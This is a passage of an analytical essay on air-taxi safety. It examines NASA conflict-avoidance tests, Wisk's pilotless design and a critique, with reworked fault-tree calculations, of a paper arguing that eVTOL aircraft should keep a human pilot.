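NASA tested a different division of work for conflicts several minutes away. *Flight Evaluation of In-Flight Strategic Path Planning Automation for Future High-Density Operations* (Barrows, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) reports flights in which software proposed new routes around the Black Hawk and up to 330 virtual aircraft. The helicopter changed course only after the pilot chose one of the proposed routes. The pilots' comments suggested that a person could keep making this choice even in dense traffic. The software did less well inside narrow flight corridors, which left little room for a detour.

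But asking the pilot for consent takes time. Baccheschi and colleagues recorded an average workload rating of about 4 when pilots had 40 seconds to choose and carry out a new route, and at least 6 when they had 15 seconds. The UAM-CAS pilot has less than 15 seconds after taking over to avoid a head-on intruder in cruise, whereas the pilots in Baccheschi's study only had to press a button.

Wisk, a company that develops air taxis, plans to carry passengers with no pilot on board. Wisk's *Self-Flying Aircraft* describes four layers of protection:

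- Wisk designs its routes to avoid busy areas.
- Each flight needs an approved flight plan, which is checked against other traffic before take-off.
- Air traffic controllers keep the aircraft apart from other traffic in flight, under instrument flight rules.
- Onboard sensors take over the pilot's job of seeing and avoiding, and the aircraft manoeuvres automatically if they detect a conflict.

The first three layers work well against aircraft that have filed flight plans and are in contact with controllers. They do little against a bird, or a drone whose operator has ignored the rules, so the onboard sensors and automation must handle those alone. Wisk describes the automatic actions as "deterministic", which normally means the same situation always produces the same manoeuvre. That makes the actions easier to test, and a remote supervisor could learn to expect them.

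NASA's flights provide evidence for only part of this last layer. The automation flew its manoeuvres reliably when it knew where the intruder was, but the Black Hawk broadcast its position throughout. Rorie and Smith note that the campaign did not test sensors for detecting aircraft that do not broadcast. Wisk's description gives no figures for how far away its sensors can detect a bird or a small drone, or for how often they would raise false alarms.

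## Does a pilot on board lower the overall risk?

Wisk plans to carry passengers with no pilot on board, while UAM-CAS relies on a pilot for the last manoeuvre. To choose between them, a regulator needs to know whether pilots prevent more accidents than they cause. Xue, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tried to quantify this in *The Necessity of a Human Pilot in eVTOL* and concluded that air taxis should keep a pilot for now. All four researchers work for Aerofugia, which makes eVTOL aircraft, and part of their analysis concerns the company's AE200, which has controls for a pilot.

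### A drone that nobody avoids

Xue and colleagues first simulated an air taxi coming in to land near a single uncontrolled drone. The air taxi flies forward at 20 metres per second and descends from 150 metres to 50 in 50 seconds. The drone starts at a random position and flies at about 10 metres per second. A run counts as a collision if the two come within 10 metres, a distance that allows for their size, the air pushed down by the rotors and errors in the drone's position.

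This happened in 18 of 10,000 runs, or 0.18%. With so few events, the true rate for these conditions could be from about 0.11% to 0.28%. The closest distance was most often between 100 and 200 metres.

Neither aircraft tries to avoid the other, so the simulation measures exposure, meaning how often they would come together by chance. It cannot show how a pilot affects the risk without further runs in which the automation avoids the drone, with and without a pilot to take over.

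The 0.18% is also a rate per encounter, so the risk per flight hour depends on how often air taxis meet such drones. Suppose an air taxi makes four flights an hour and neither aircraft avoids the other. To keep collisions below one in 100 million flight hours, the limit that Xue and colleagues use for system failures, a stray drone could be near the approach on at most one flight in about 720,000. Stray drones are probably more common than that, so an air taxi needs some way to avoid them, but a computer could do this as well as a pilot.

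Xue and colleagues argue that the many passes at 100 to 200 metres are a reason for having a pilot, because such passes need constant monitoring and a person can better judge what an uncooperative drone might do. But the pilot has to see the drone first. At 150 metres, a drone half a metre across spans about 0.2 degrees of the pilot's view, less than the distant aeroplanes that the Canadian investigators considered almost impossible to detect.

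The paper also gives incident rates for Chinese general aviation. Between 2017 and 2021, bird strikes fell from about one per 10,000 flight hours to one per 100,000. Unauthorised drones accounted for about 61% of encounters with tall obstacles and airborne objects, and seven aircraft were lost in collisions with power lines. These were conventional aeroplanes and helicopters, so the figures describe the risk that remains with a pilot on board. They don't measure how many accidents pilots prevented.

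### A fault tree with a pilot in it

Xue and colleagues estimated the pilot's contribution using a fault tree, a diagram for calculating the probability of a particular failure. The analyst puts the failure at the top, lists what could cause it, then what could cause each of those causes, and continues down to faults with known rates. If two independent faults must both occur, their probabilities multiply. If either is enough, the combined probability is roughly their sum.

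The failure at the top of this fault tree is the loss of one of the AE200's eight electric motors when the automatic fault handling has also failed. No intruder is involved. A motor failure alone should not be dangerous, because the flight control computers detect it and share the thrust among the other seven. It becomes dangerous if the computers receive no information about the fault, if their fault-handling logic fails, or if their commands do not reach the motors.

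Xue and colleagues put the probability of this combination without a pilot at $10^{-8}$ per flight hour. They divided the safety target evenly among the branches of the tree, rather than calculating the figure from the reliability of the parts, and checked the resulting rates against published ranges for similar components.

For the tree with a pilot, they raised the probability of the combination to $10^{-6}$, because low-altitude airspace is busier and less orderly. The pilot then has to shut down the failed motor with an overhead switch and steady the aircraft with the control stick. They assumed that the pilot fails to do this one time in 100:

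$$10^{-6} \times 10^{-2} = 10^{-8}$$

The risk is therefore the same with or without a pilot. The two trees assume different conditions, and Xue and colleagues never compare the two arrangements under the same conditions. The next table uses their figures to make that comparison.

| Risk per flight hour | No pilot | Pilot who fails 1 time in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal conditions | $10^{-8}$ (in the paper) | $10^{-10}$ |
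| Harder conditions | $10^{-6}$ | $10^{-8}$ (in the paper) |

In both rows the pilot makes the aircraft 100 times safer, but this factor follows directly from the assumed error rate. Xue and colleagues say their pilot makes up for a less reliable system rather than adding a safety margin to a reliable one.

Heavy traffic and stray drones are little reason to make the system 100 times less reliable, because they make a collision more likely but do not make a motor burn out or a computer lose its output.

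The target is debatable too. Xue and colleagues cite the US rule for large aeroplanes, but the FAA's guidance on complying with that rule, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), gives a limit of $10^{-9}$ for catastrophic failures, which is ten times stricter. British regulators derived that number from their work on Concorde. They took the rate of severe accidents as about one per million flight hours, attributed a tenth of those to aircraft systems, and divided that tenth among an assumed 100 kinds of catastrophic failure. To meet the stricter limit under the harder conditions, the pilot could fail only one time in 1,000.

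### If the pilot fails more often

The FAA advises manufacturers who cannot validate an important assumption to add a margin, or to show that their conclusion still holds if the assumption is wrong. Xue and colleagues took the error rate of one in 100 from general methods for estimating human error, including a handbook written mainly for nuclear power plants. They call it cautious, but also say that trained operators doing repetitive tasks make errors at rates of "a few percent or lower". The next table reworks their calculation with other error rates, keeping the system failure at $10^{-6}$.

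| Pilot fails | Risk per flight hour | Compared with the paper's target of $10^{-8}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 time in 1,000 | $10^{-9}$ | 10 times lower |
| 1 time in 100 (the paper) | $10^{-8}$ | Equal |
| 3 times in 100 | $3 \times 10^{-8}$ | 3 times higher |
| 1 time in 10 | $10^{-7}$ | 10 times higher |
| 1 time in 2 | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | 50 times higher |

The risk with a pilot is still lower in every row than the $10^{-6}$ risk without one, but it exceeds the target once the error rate rises much above one in 100.

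An error rate of one in ten is plausible in a sudden emergency. In the simulator study by Rorie and colleagues, pilots in cruise departed from resolution advisories (RAs) at least that often, though perhaps sometimes with good reason. Xue and colleagues cite research suggesting that some low-altitude helicopter emergencies leave the pilot only 1 to 1.5 seconds to act. NASA's simulator pilots took 2.05 seconds on average to begin following an RA they were expecting, so most pilots would act too late in an emergency that short.

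The paper's breakdown of the pilot's task is also optimistic. It lists four possible errors and assigns each a quarter of the 1%, or 0.25%: not using the shutdown switch, using it wrongly, not correcting with the stick, and correcting wrongly. But Xue and colleagues say that in demanding conditions people leave out an action up to 1% of the time. If the pilot omitted each of the two actions 1% of the time and did each one wrongly 0.01% of the time, the total error rate would be about 2% and the risk twice the target. The list also leaves out errors in two earlier steps, noticing that the automation has not dealt with the failure and working out which of eight motors has stopped.

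The FAA does not consider it currently feasible to quantify crew errors. It asks manufacturers to verify that the aircraft gives the necessary warning, that the crew will recognise it, and that they can reasonably respond in time. If so, the safety analysis may assume the crew succeeds. Otherwise, the manufacturer has to change the task or the system.

Boeing relied on an assumption of this kind for the 737 MAX, under an earlier version of the guidance. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and counter an automatic system that wrongly pushed the nose down. Boeing tested this in a simulator by moving the tail surface that the system controls, but did not reproduce the sensor fault that could activate the system. In service, that fault also triggered a stall warning and alerts about speed and height.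 The crews of two airliners did not respond as Boeing had assumed, and 346 people died.

The day before the first crash, a different crew faced the same fault on the same aircraft. They switched off the automatic trim and landed safely, so the outcome depended partly on the crew.

### When one fault disables both

Multiplying the two probabilities is correct only if the pilot fails independently of the automation. Xue and colleagues acknowledge that assuming this is a simplification, because workload and the state of the aircraft affect the pilot. A more serious problem is that, in the AE200 as they describe it, the pilot's control inputs pass through the flight control computers. If the automatic fault handling failed because those computers cannot send commands, moving the stick will not help. If it failed because information about the fault is missing, the pilot may not know which motor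 to shut down.

A simple extension of the calculation, not from the paper, shows how much this matters. Let $q$ be the probability of the system failure, $p$ the pilot's error rate and $\beta$ the share of system failures that also leave the pilot unable to act:

$$P = q\,[\beta + (1-\beta)\,p]$$

| Share of system failures that also disable the pilot | Risk per flight hour, with $q = 10^{-6}$ and $p = 10^{-2}$ |
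|---|---|
| None | $1 \times 10^{-8}$ |
| 1% | $2 \times 10^{-8}$ |
| 10% | $1.1 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| One third | $3.4 \times 10^{-7}$ |

If the three ways of losing the fault handling were equally likely and only the loss of commands disabled the pilot, the pilot could not help in one third of these losses. Even a pilot who never made a mistake would then leave the risk at 33 times the target.

Like the AE200, every eVTOL design now proposed puts a computer between the pilot's controls and the rotors, according to Neogi and colleagues. They consider it unclear what, if anything, a pilot could do if that computer failed completely on an aircraft with eight rotors. A manufacturer could give the pilot a separate path to the rotors by adding a simple backup controller with its own wiring. But automation could use the same path, so the improvement would not come from the pilot alone.

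Traffic avoidance has a similar weakness, because the alert that prompts a UAM-CAS pilot to take over depends on the same sensors as the automated manoeuvre.

### What a pilot adds

The best argument for having a pilot on board is that people can deal with situations that no designer foresaw. *The Contributions of Human Operators to Safety and Risk Mitigation* (Sarter, Panesar and Bhardwaj, 2023) examined 14 airliner accidents in which the crew prevented a worse outcome. It found that pilots knew when to depart from a checklist and could solve new problems by trial and error. One was United Airlines flight 232, which lost all hydraulic control in 1989. The crew steered it to a runway using engine thrust, and many of those on board survived.

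An air taxi pilot facing an intruder would have much less time and help than the crew of flight 232, who had about 45 minutes and the assistance of an off-duty instructor on board. Sarter and colleagues stress the value of a second pilot, who shares the work and watches the instruments. Many air taxis will have only one pilot, and Alomar and Shafqat (2026), in *Enhancing Safety and Workload Management in eVTOL Cockpits*, warn that flying alone over a dense city puts intense demands on that pilot's attention and judgement.

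A pilot is more useful when there are minutes to decide. If an air taxi has to make a forced landing, one site may be safer for the passengers and another for people on the ground. According to Xue and colleagues, aviation rules do not specify how an automated system should make that choice or who would be responsible for it. With a pilot on board, the law already makes one person responsible. A pilot can also deal with a sick or disruptive passenger.

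Xue and colleagues add that a pilot could stop the aircraft from reacting to false alarms. They imagine a city with 500 air taxis, each making 20 flights of 15 minutes a day, and a false alarm rate of 0.01% per minute. That produces about 15 false alarms a day across the fleet but only about one a month per aircraft, so a pilot would get little practice at telling false alarms from real ones. The pilot would also need an independent view of the sky to do it.

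### Why relying on one is risky

Supporters of pilotless aircraft often point out that pilot error causes a large proportion of accidents. The Air Current's *What a safety debate about self-driving cars means for self-flying aircraft* gives a Wisk white paper as a typical example. Wisk has a commercial interest in this argument, just as Aerofugia has in the opposite one. The proportion alone doesn't show whether a pilot on board lowers the overall risk, because it leaves out the accidents that pilots prevent. Neogi and colleagues say there is little data on how people keep flights safe.

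Pilots sometimes turn a manageable failure into a disaster. TransAsia Airways flight 235, which Sarter and colleagues also discuss, crashed in Taipei in 2015 after one engine lost power and the crew shut down the other. The tree in the AE200 analysis leaves out this kind of error, because its pilot acts only after the automation has failed and so can never make things worse.

A rough calculation shows how much such errors could matter. Xue and colleagues cite a typical failure rate of $10^{-5}$ per flight hour for a motor drive unit. With eight of them, the AE200 would have a failure about once in 12,500 hours, and the automation would handle nearly all of these correctly. Under the harder conditions, the pilot prevents about one accident per million hours. If pilots intervened wrongly and lost the aircraft in just 1.2% of the failures that the automation was handling, they would cause as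 many accidents as they prevented. With the more reliable system of the first tree, the break-even point is about one in 8,000 of these failures. Better automation therefore leaves the pilot fewer accidents to prevent but almost as many opportunities for harmful interference.

Future pilots may never learn some skills, besides losing others through lack of practice. Vertical's *Stick and rudder not required* describes "simplified vehicle operations", an industry approach that uses automation to reduce the skills a pilot has to learn. This makes sense for normal flying, but it conflicts with relying on the pilot to rescue the aircraft when the automation cannot.

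Monitoring the automation is also unreliable. Neogi and colleagues report a simulation of a drone delivery service in which researchers at Penn State tried several ways of having human and automated team members check one another's work. One drone had a failing battery, and none of the methods detected it perfectly. The checks added to the team's workload and came too late when the team was busy. Airline crews guard against this with procedures that require the two pilots to check each other, which a pilot flying alone cannot do.

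A manufacturer may also fit less capable equipment because a pilot is on board. Xue and colleagues count it as an advantage that a piloted aircraft can manage with less capable sensors, which are lighter and cheaper. But fitting worse sensors gives up some of the safety that the pilot adds. The pilot also takes up a seat. Vertical's *Vahana eVTOL aims for ‘direct to autonomy’* reports that A3, Airbus's Silicon Valley offshoot, argued that a passive backup pilot in its Vahana air taxi made sense neither economically nor for safety.

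Some accidents can happen without any component failing. When a drone comes from the left in UAM-CAS, for example, neither the automation nor the pilot acts until the drone reaches the warning envelope. A fault tree built from component failures would miss this. Neogi and colleagues describe an MIT method for finding unsafe combinations of actions, such as two controllers both acting or neither acting. It also covers transfers of control from one controller to the other, such as the UAM-CAS takeover.

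Analysis will still miss some hazards, and Neogi and colleagues recommend introducing new divisions of work in stages. They suggest starting with jobs such as hurricane relief and fighting wildfires, where the public benefit justifies more risk, and collecting data that could reveal problems before they cause accidents.
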